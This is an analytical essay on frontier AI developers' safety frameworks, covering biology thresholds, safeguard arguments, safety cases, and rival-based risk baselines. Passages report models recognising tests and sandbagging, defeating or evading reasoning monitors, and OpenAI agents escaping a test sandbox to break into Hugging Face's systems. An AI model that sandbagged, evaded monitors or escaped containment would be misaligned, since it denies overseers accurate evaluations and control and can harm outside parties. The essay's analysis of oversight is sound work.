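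Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A developer that cited the headline result as proof of safety would make the same mistake as in the calculation above, treating a failure to detect something as evidence that it was absent.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the chatbot group than of the internet group reached the step. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, they estimated that chatbots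 made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial comes fairly close to the comparison in OpenAI's High threshold, which measures help against the tools of 2021, because the control group had no chatbots. But nobody has agreed whether 1.42 times is "meaningful" help, so a company can't use these numbers to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. These models may have crossed it if 1.42 times is enough, but probably didn't if the bar is a tripling.

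The trial suggests that screen-based tests overstate what beginners can do with a model. Models were already beating experts on such tests, yet participants found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer that an expert would catch. This supports OpenAI's view that a high score alone does not establish danger. But 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

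Such trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, it described an older generation of models. OpenAI says frequent releases require automated tests, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. A company that releases a new model every few weeks could not run an eight-week trial on each, so most verdicts will rest on tests that were last checked against real laboratory work some time ago.

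### Models that recognise a test

Errors can also come from the model rather than the testers, because it may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, including by doing worse on purpose. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" when the results differ significantly from performance in real conditions. This is the most troublesome source of error for a threshold, because it can make the most capable models look the safest.

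Developers now check individual models for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its newest frontier model, has a separate section on both within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a commentary on the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi says that awareness of being tested is much higher in this model, but that its effect on the results is unclear, with evidence in both directions. thezvi also says that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

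A model that recognises a capability test might try harder on it, as students usually do in exams. The test would be undermined if the model also had a reason to score badly. Researchers can look for such reasons in the model's written reasoning, but according to thezvi, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when motivated to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored. The second option is sensible, but it requires the company to know that the model is sandbagging and roughly by how much. OpenAI's exploratory levels for loss of control have the same problem. At the middle level, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At the top level, monitoring can no longer reliably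 rule out that the model is evading human control. A model at either level might be able to hide that fact from the tests meant to show it. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommended standard for misaligned systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Would another company reach the same verdict?

Customers and officials may want to know whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. The three biggest developers use similar language for their biology thresholds, but the details differ.

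Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The notes *CB Threat Models* explain the CB-1 label and report that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" that threshold. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. The 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* derives these by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it.

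| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No date given |
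| OpenAI Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model works with tools alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or carrying out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological one | No date given |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
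| Google DeepMind Critical Capability Level | Depends on the path to harm | The minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm along that path | No mitigations in place |

A model that could help a novice with the nerve agent attack on a railway station might reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's CB-1. Anthropic requires serious potential for catastrophic damage, and says that by catastrophic risk it generally means things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

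The gap is wider for a model that can run laboratory equipment. Suppose it could synthesise a known, regulated virus from start to finish without human help, but could not design a new one. Under OpenAI's definition this model is Critical, which could stop work at the company. Under Anthropic's it would presumably reach the CB-1 threshold, since a beginner could use it, but not CB-2, which covers only novel weapons. Anthropic would then plan to maintain or improve the protections it already uses for CB-1 models, and could release this one with those protections.

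The two companies can also disagree about how to classify a model that helps experts. A model that enabled an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen, but did not help spread it, could be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic, because CB-2 covers the whole process through to dissemination. The reverse might be true for a new virus that spread as widely as COVID-19 but killed only a small share of the people it infected, because Anthropic's comparison would cover it, while OpenAI's example is an agent with high mortality.

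It is harder to say where Google DeepMind would put these models, because the answer depends heavily on which paths to harm its analysts choose. "Below" also means something different there, because the company's Tracked Capability Levels trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigations before a model becomes critical, as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains. A Google model just under its critical level may therefore get extra precautions that OpenAI's framework would not require for a model just under High.

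Even one company's verdicts may not be comparable over time. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the change as a move from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to functionally replacing a world-leading specialist. On that description, a model that gave such a team substantial help without replacing the specialist could have been above the old threshold but below the new one. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new definition may well be better, but verdicts on a model from April and one from June would be based on different definitions.

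Agreeing on the wording of a threshold would not be enough to make companies' verdicts comparable. One company might declare a model over the line because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, while another might wait for positive evidence. They might also put different amounts of effort into eliciting the model's abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

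## How safeguards make a dangerous model releasable

OpenAI does not have to make a model less capable to release it above the High threshold. In the change log to its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". A model that could teach a beginner to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so when it is released. The case for releasing it is that safeguards will prevent beginners from getting those instructions.

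### From safeguards report to release

OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Staff list the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each one. They decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. They write this up in the Safeguards Report, along with any notable limitations, and the Safety Advisory Group reads it together with the Capabilities Report. OpenAI notes that this pair of reports parallels Anthropic's policy.

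Under the previous version of the framework, OpenAI re-ran its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach "flawed". A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, much like a model that has none, but a user with a good jailbreak could still get all of that knowledge out of it. Testing each safeguard separately is better, but the old method produced a rating that OpenAI could compare with a fixed limit, the "medium risk" that Goldman and Kahn describe, whereas the new one produces a judgement that the safeguards are enough.

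For misuse by malicious users, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. The evidence might be how much effort expert testers needed to break it, or the results of public bounties for jailbreaks.
- Monitoring will catch malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". Here OpenAI might measure how reliably its monitors detect misuse, how fast staff respond and how many accounts testers can open unnoticed.
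- The people who have access will not misuse it. OpenAI might check identities, or release the model to gradually wider groups and watch for abuse.

OpenAI's rule requires "one or more" of these arguments for each known route to harm. The company says it believes in layers of protection, but a single argument satisfies the rule, and if that argument is wrong, the company may have nothing to fall back on.

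The rule for models that might cause harm on their own works the same way. Under it, a developer can argue that the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so it has no means of doing damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The escape happened during testing, so it was not a failure of a release decision, but it discredited an argument that could have been sufficient by itself under the 2025 rule.

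### Who accepts the remaining risk

The advisory group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk rival models already create. OpenAI says the group will try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". This is a reasonable instruction, but it means the group must treat disruption to a release as a drawback.

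OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions on the group's behalf. A member who regularly advised against releases would therefore need the executives they had opposed to reappoint them, which puts members in a weak position to resist. There is no public evidence that anyone has lost their place for opposing releases.

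OpenAI does not require the board's Safety and Security Committee to approve a release beforehand, so the committee's review may come after the public has the model. A late review matters more if the company publishes the model's weights than if it only offers access through its own service, both of which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts as deployment. The board could order the company to switch off a service, but it could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

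The procedure also gives doubters inside the company some help, because employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. OpenAI promises to give outsiders its reasoning for major releases and, for models above High, information about the safeguards, though it may redact either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

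One acceptance can also cover later releases. Every new frontier model has to go through the process, but an update to an existing model can skip it if an earlier Safeguards Report already addresses the update's risks. This avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the earlier report carries over to the update.

### Safety cases

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to describe its decisions in terms of safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and stress that each one concerns a system "in a given context". A model could therefore be acceptably safe for a hundred vetted hospitals but unsafe for the general public.

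*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, lists the usual arguments in a safety case for AI: the model lacks the dangerous ability, controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Once a developer has placed a model above a threshold, it can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. A deceptive user might also trick a model that is unlikely to attempt harm into helping with it. The case that a model is safe from misuse therefore rests mainly on the controls.

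OpenAI was modest about safety cases at first. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines, which did not cover deployment, called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI doubted that safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

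Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training it depends most on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain how the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls. The reviews don't always end in release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because meeting its safety standards required more time.

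The advisory group's role is less clear in OpenAI's blog post than in its 2025 framework. The framework made the group responsible for assessing the safeguards, whereas OpenAI now writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The post does not set rules, and the looser wording may only mean that the group does not need to see every minor step. OpenAI has also brought in four outside assessors, but their first assessments concern training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

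In its risk reports, Anthropic may argue that a model's risks are low even after placing it below a threshold, as it did in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI, by contrast, can stop once it finds that a model is below High. Anthropic's approach is better for models near a threshold, because the argument doesn't depend on classifying the model correctly. But its policy at the time was that risks should be at "acceptable levels", and Anthropic both wrote the report and decided what was acceptable.

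### What "99.5% blocked" leaves out

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block 99.5% of attempts to get help with an attack. Whether this is reassuring depends on two other numbers:

successful attacks a year = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a helped attempt succeeds

The total includes some attacks that would have succeeded without the model, so it overstates what the release adds. The numbers below are invented.

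| Serious attempts a year | Share blocked | Attempts that get help | Chance that a helped attempt succeeds | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.5% | 1 | 1% | One in 100 years |
| 200 | 99.5% | 1 | 20% | One in 5 years |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | 100 | 1% | 1 a year |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | 100 | 20% | 20 a year |
| 200 | 90% | 20 | 1% | One in 5 years |

At the same 99.5% blocking rate, the expected number of attacks varies by a factor of 2,000. Safeguards that stop only 90% of a few inept attackers can leave less harm than safeguards that stop 99.5% of a large number. Twenty thousand serious attempts a year would be far too many for nerve agents but perhaps not for cyberattacks, so a blocking rate that is good enough for cyberattacks might be far too low for nerve agents.

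What the developer counts also matters. If 99.5% is the share of requests blocked, and each request has an independent chance of getting through, an attacker who rephrases a question 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.995^500). But one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. An attacker who needed ten separate answers would have to send about 2,000 requests on average, and a company that suspends suspicious accounts ought to notice. The formula uses the share of attackers who get through, which can't be calculated from the share of requests blocked alone.

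Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's safeguards blocked most requests for information about biological weapons and poisons, but that some users received step-by-step answers a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The report leaves out how many of those users meant harm and how much the answers would have helped them, and both are needed to judge how serious this was.

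Developers sometimes publish a precise figure for the share of attacks that get through. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the new safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a 270-fold reduction. The attackers were trying to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which someone could use to train another model with similar abilities and no safeguards.

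The other two terms are harder to estimate. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of how often beginners succeed at laboratory work with a chatbot's help, but not of how often they would succeed in making a real weapon. The number of attempts is uncertain because a company can count suspicious requests but often cannot tell whether they come from a terrorist, a student or a novelist.

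### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit to measure how much they commit companies to do. It used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of three of the four areas, another did so for governance, and two more reviewed the results.

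Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
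| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The ceiling is evidence that better commitments are practical, because a company could triple the median score by promising only things that some competitor already promises. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

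The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that covers how much risk is tolerable. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. In the method SaferAI used as its benchmark, a company first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then sets a required level of performance for its safeguards and uses a risk model to show that meeting this level keeps the remaining risk below the limit. Without a stated tolerance, even exhaustive testing cannot show that a filter is good enough. The study also found that no company publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it models, so outsiders cannot do the calculation themselves.

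SaferAI acknowledges several limits of its study, mainly that it scored companies' documents rather than their practice. A company with excellent engineers would score low if its policy was vague, and a company could score high even if it broke its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study also checked whether commitments were present rather than whether they were good, so a company could earn points for thresholds set too high to catch anything. The distinction between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is also partly subjective.

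SaferAI's ratings also have some smaller problems. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and disclosed this. Anthropic's winning score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI's researchers describe their criteria as aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because it counted explicit commitments and ignored safety research and model cards.

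A score of 18% therefore means that a reader of the framework can predict rather little of what the company will do, not that the company has 18% of the safeguards it needs. SaferAI concludes that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

### "Sufficiently minimise"

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens this to making it small enough, and OpenAI publishes no figure for how small that is. OpenAI put this more plainly when it announced the framework, writing that the advisory group tells leadership whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

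Academic definitions do not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, but does not define "unacceptable". That is fine in a paper about how to build an argument, because a regulator or the public could set the standard, but in a company's framework the company sets it.

OpenAI also doesn't specify how sure the advisory group has to be. The group must be "confident", which could mean that it thinks the safeguards will probably hold, or that it has tried for months to break them and failed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards generally do not mention a level of assurance, and that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the standard but a bit harsh on the whole document, since OpenAI does commit to a procedure and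 to publishing some of the results.

With so little fixed, a company could accept more risk under pressure, or demand more than before, without changing the wording of its framework. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That compares the safeguards with those on earlier, mostly less capable models, so they could still leave more risk than before if the model's abilities have grown faster than the safeguards have improved.

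### Letting benefits outweigh a measured risk

xAI's provision that the benefits of a release may outweigh a risk found by a benchmark is more candid than most. On a charitable reading, it is about bad tests. A model that answered 6% of the restricted questions, just over xAI's limit, might be hardly more dangerous than one that answered 4%. But if the trouble is that the test is inaccurate, the company should run a better test. The benefits of the model have no bearing on whether the measurement was right.

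The provision could also mean that xAI accepts the risk as real and considers it worth taking. Regulators routinely weigh risks against benefits, and refusing to release a useful model has downsides too, perhaps including delayed medical research. But for rare catastrophes, this comparison can permit large risks. Suppose a release brings $2 billion in benefits and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If one values each life at $10 million, the ten expected deaths amount to an expected loss of $100 million, far less than the benefits. The benefits would exceed the expected loss until the added chance of an attack reached one in fifty.

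Few people outside the company would agree to a one-in-fifty chance of 10,000 deaths for one product. Those who died might never have used the model, while the company would earn part of the $2 billion. The company would also be estimating the benefits of its own product, and would have an obvious interest in a high estimate.

xAI admits that it trades risk against benefit, but companies that do not mention benefits weigh them too. According to Business Today, OpenAI could not make GPT-5's safeguards too strict because they might have blocked health researchers and other legitimate users. This is a reasonable concern, but it means that OpenAI let the model's usefulness influence how many dangerous answers would get through. When a company calls such safeguards "sufficient", outsiders cannot tell how much it based that judgement on low risk and how much on the product's value.

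### Would fixed safeguards be out of date?

Developers have a good reason not to specify exact safeguards years in advance, because the list would be out of date by the time they needed it. OpenAI warns against reading its illustrative examples as a definitive checklist and says many of the techniques need further research. Much of the framework that the company was rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

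Experience supports this. A company that had promised in 2025 to keep its most capable models in a sandbox could have kept that promise until the Hugging Face incident and still been unprepared. Monitoring can also become outdated. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. SaferAI accepts that discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain, but it still marks companies down for promising to develop safeguards instead of specifying them.

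But this is a better argument against prescribing safeguards than against prescribing the results they must achieve. A company could leave its choice of filters open and still publish, before testing a model, how many skilled testers must fail to break it, for how long, and how much risk may remain. OpenAI's procedure already calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so at least some of these numbers should exist inside the company.

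OpenAI has published one such target for the monitoring of its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The time limits would still make sense if engineers replaced every component of the system. A limit of this kind may be too lax, since a fast model may do a lot of damage in half an hour, but anyone who thinks so can point to the number and argue for a lower one.

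## Measuring a model's risk against what rivals have released

Safeguards that leave a good deal of risk may still look sufficient if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Developers therefore often estimate a model's marginal risk (the risk its release adds to some baseline) instead of its absolute risk (the total). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this approach generally sensible, partly because the probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they worry about using competitors' released models as the baseline. In October 2025 they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

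### Which baseline?

OpenAI compares a model with 2021 tools in its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic compares a model with 2023 AI models in its threshold for novel weapons. These baselines are fixed, so a rival's latest chatbot doesn't affect either comparison. OpenAI also excludes frontier AI from the baseline when it asks whether a risk is "net new", so a danger can stay on its list even after several companies' models have made it possible.

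Other companies have used baselines that change over time. According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat, meaning that the threat would not occur without that particular model. Amazon looks for a material improvement on public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft's comparison includes currently available open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

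The verdict on a model's risk can depend on the choice of baseline. As an invented example, suppose novices have a 3.3% chance of making a known chemical weapon with a new model's help.

| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Chance with the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 3.3% | 230% |
| The company's own previous model | 1.5% | 3.3% | 120% |
| Best rival model on sale | 3% | 3.3% | 10% |

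A company using 2021 as its baseline would find that the model more than triples a novice's chances, and would presumably put it above the threshold. A company comparing it with the best rival model would find a 10% increase, which it might well call insignificant. Under Meta's test, the model would probably not be critical, because novices could do almost as well without it.

Meta's test also gives an odd result if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. The threat would remain if either model were removed, so neither uniquely enables it, even though the threat would not exist if neither had been released.

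The timing of the comparison also matters. If a company compares its model with rivals' when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, a model that matches them does not cross it, and nobody has to show that its safeguards are good enough. If the company makes the comparison afterwards, it has already classified the model as dangerous and has to explain why weaker safeguards are acceptable.

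Fixed baselines have problems of their own. By 2030, free software may give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, but a company held to a 2021 baseline would still have to guard against giving help that everybody already has. Testing models against that baseline would also become hard, because the control group in a laboratory trial would have to work without tools they use every day.

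The case for comparing with other models is strongest when the danger is theft. If anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing a company's own. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also appears to allow comparisons with open models for security, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether it allows them for other safety measures.

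A regulator could let companies compare their models only with ones already judged safe, so that a careless rival would not set the standard. But if each new model only has to resemble the one before it, the tenth may be much more dangerous than the first, which is the only one anybody examined.

### Ten small increases

If a rule allows each release to add 10% to the existing risk, and each one does, five releases raise the risk by 61% (1.1^5 = 1.61) and ten raise it by 159% (1.1^10 = 2.59), though all of them pass. Under a rule that capped the risk at 50% above its original level, the fifth release would have failed.

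These releases can come from different companies. If six companies each released two models a year, the risk could triple in a year (1.1^12 = 3.14), and each company could say that neither of its models had added more than 10%.

This is the most that such a rule would allow, not a forecast. Many releases would add less than 10%, companies retire old models, and defences may improve. If each release added 10% of the original risk, rather than 10% of the risk at the time, ten releases would double the risk.

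But an increase of 10% is also too small for a trial of the usual size to detect. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 50% to 55%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group. A company could run a trial of that size after each of ten releases and honestly report no significant increase every time.

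Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" effect and note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". They also describe a faster version in which one developer drops its safeguards and several others respond at once.

### OpenAI's four conditions

A rival clause lets a developer relax its requirements because of what competitors have done. OpenAI added one in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets four conditions:

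- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment;
- it has assessed that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition permits a lot by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts to get dangerous help, and a careless rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 18 times as many attempts as before. It is also easy to be more protective than rivals whose protections are poor, and SaferAI gave every company's framework a low score.

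So the third condition matters most, and it is very hard to verify. According to Williams and colleagues, a company has to establish three things: that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to establish the first even for their own models, and they define their thresholds differently. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. To establish the second, a company would have to know about safeguards that its rival may keep secret, and it cannot discover all of them by using the product.

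When OpenAI cannot rule out that its own model is dangerous, it has sometimes assumed the worst and added safeguards. Assuming the worst about a rival's model would instead give it a reason to remove them. Anyone who overestimates a rival's capabilities, or underestimates its safeguards, will conclude too readily that the damage is already done. OpenAI is therefore right to demand rigorous confirmation, provided that it does so in practice.

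Rivals can also influence a release without any of the four conditions being met. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". This part of the procedure doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything. The group might therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's were weak, and describe them simply as sufficient. It would be very difficult for an outsider to find out whether the group has ever reasoned like this.

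### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. It also had to consult governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's own thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would also call for the US government to step in.

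In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its policy. That pledge had applied unless a rival's conduct excused Anthropic from it. Anthropic now promises to delay only if certain things are true of its rivals, and only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. The July 2026 version sets out the following commitments.

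| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until, as far as it can tell, it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
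| Anything else | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also says that if a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

The last row of the table matters most because it covers the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It also covers the case where Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. In that second case, the pledge stayed in force under the old policy, but the new policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait.

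A pause that depends on a lead also shrinks the lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and regards a lead of one month as insignificant. If the rival keeps working, Anthropic's promise to pause lapses after two months, whether or not its safeguards are ready. If all the American companies paused together, they might have most of a year before Chinese developers caught up.

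Some of Anthropic's plans still do not depend on what its rivals do. The company intends to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But any company is free to pause, so the clarification gives outsiders nothing more to hold Anthropic to.

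### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to make a convincing case. It also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and that it might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security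 community.

The point about security is a good reason to think Anthropic could not have both met the old standard and stayed at the frontier. But Anthropic could still have kept its old promise by not building models it could not protect. Its case therefore depends on its claim that the world would be worse off if it fell behind.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, which also published the study by Williams and colleagues, describes another justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, much as OpenAI has a reason to dispute a Critical verdict. Anthropic responded by weakening the consequence of that declaration, but it could instead have kept the consequence and let someone else decide whether a model had passed the threshold.

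Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his list of complaints, in which he also quotes Anthropic as commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but Calvin's point was about what the company is bound to do, and he is largely right about that.

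The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose some of this reasoning. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on comparisons to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If comparisons play a major role, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report without the explicit approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

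Such a report would be an awkward way to win public acceptance for a release, since the company would have to say that the risk was high and that it was proceeding anyway. It could still settle the argument inside the company. If an employee objected that a model was dangerous, the company would reply that the board already knew this and had approved the release because other models were dangerous too.

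### "If we don't, others will"

The argument from competitors' conduct is sometimes sound. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model that anyone can use without restrictions, a determined attacker refused elsewhere will use that model instead. A second company's filters then do little to stop that attacker and may inconvenience legitimate researchers.

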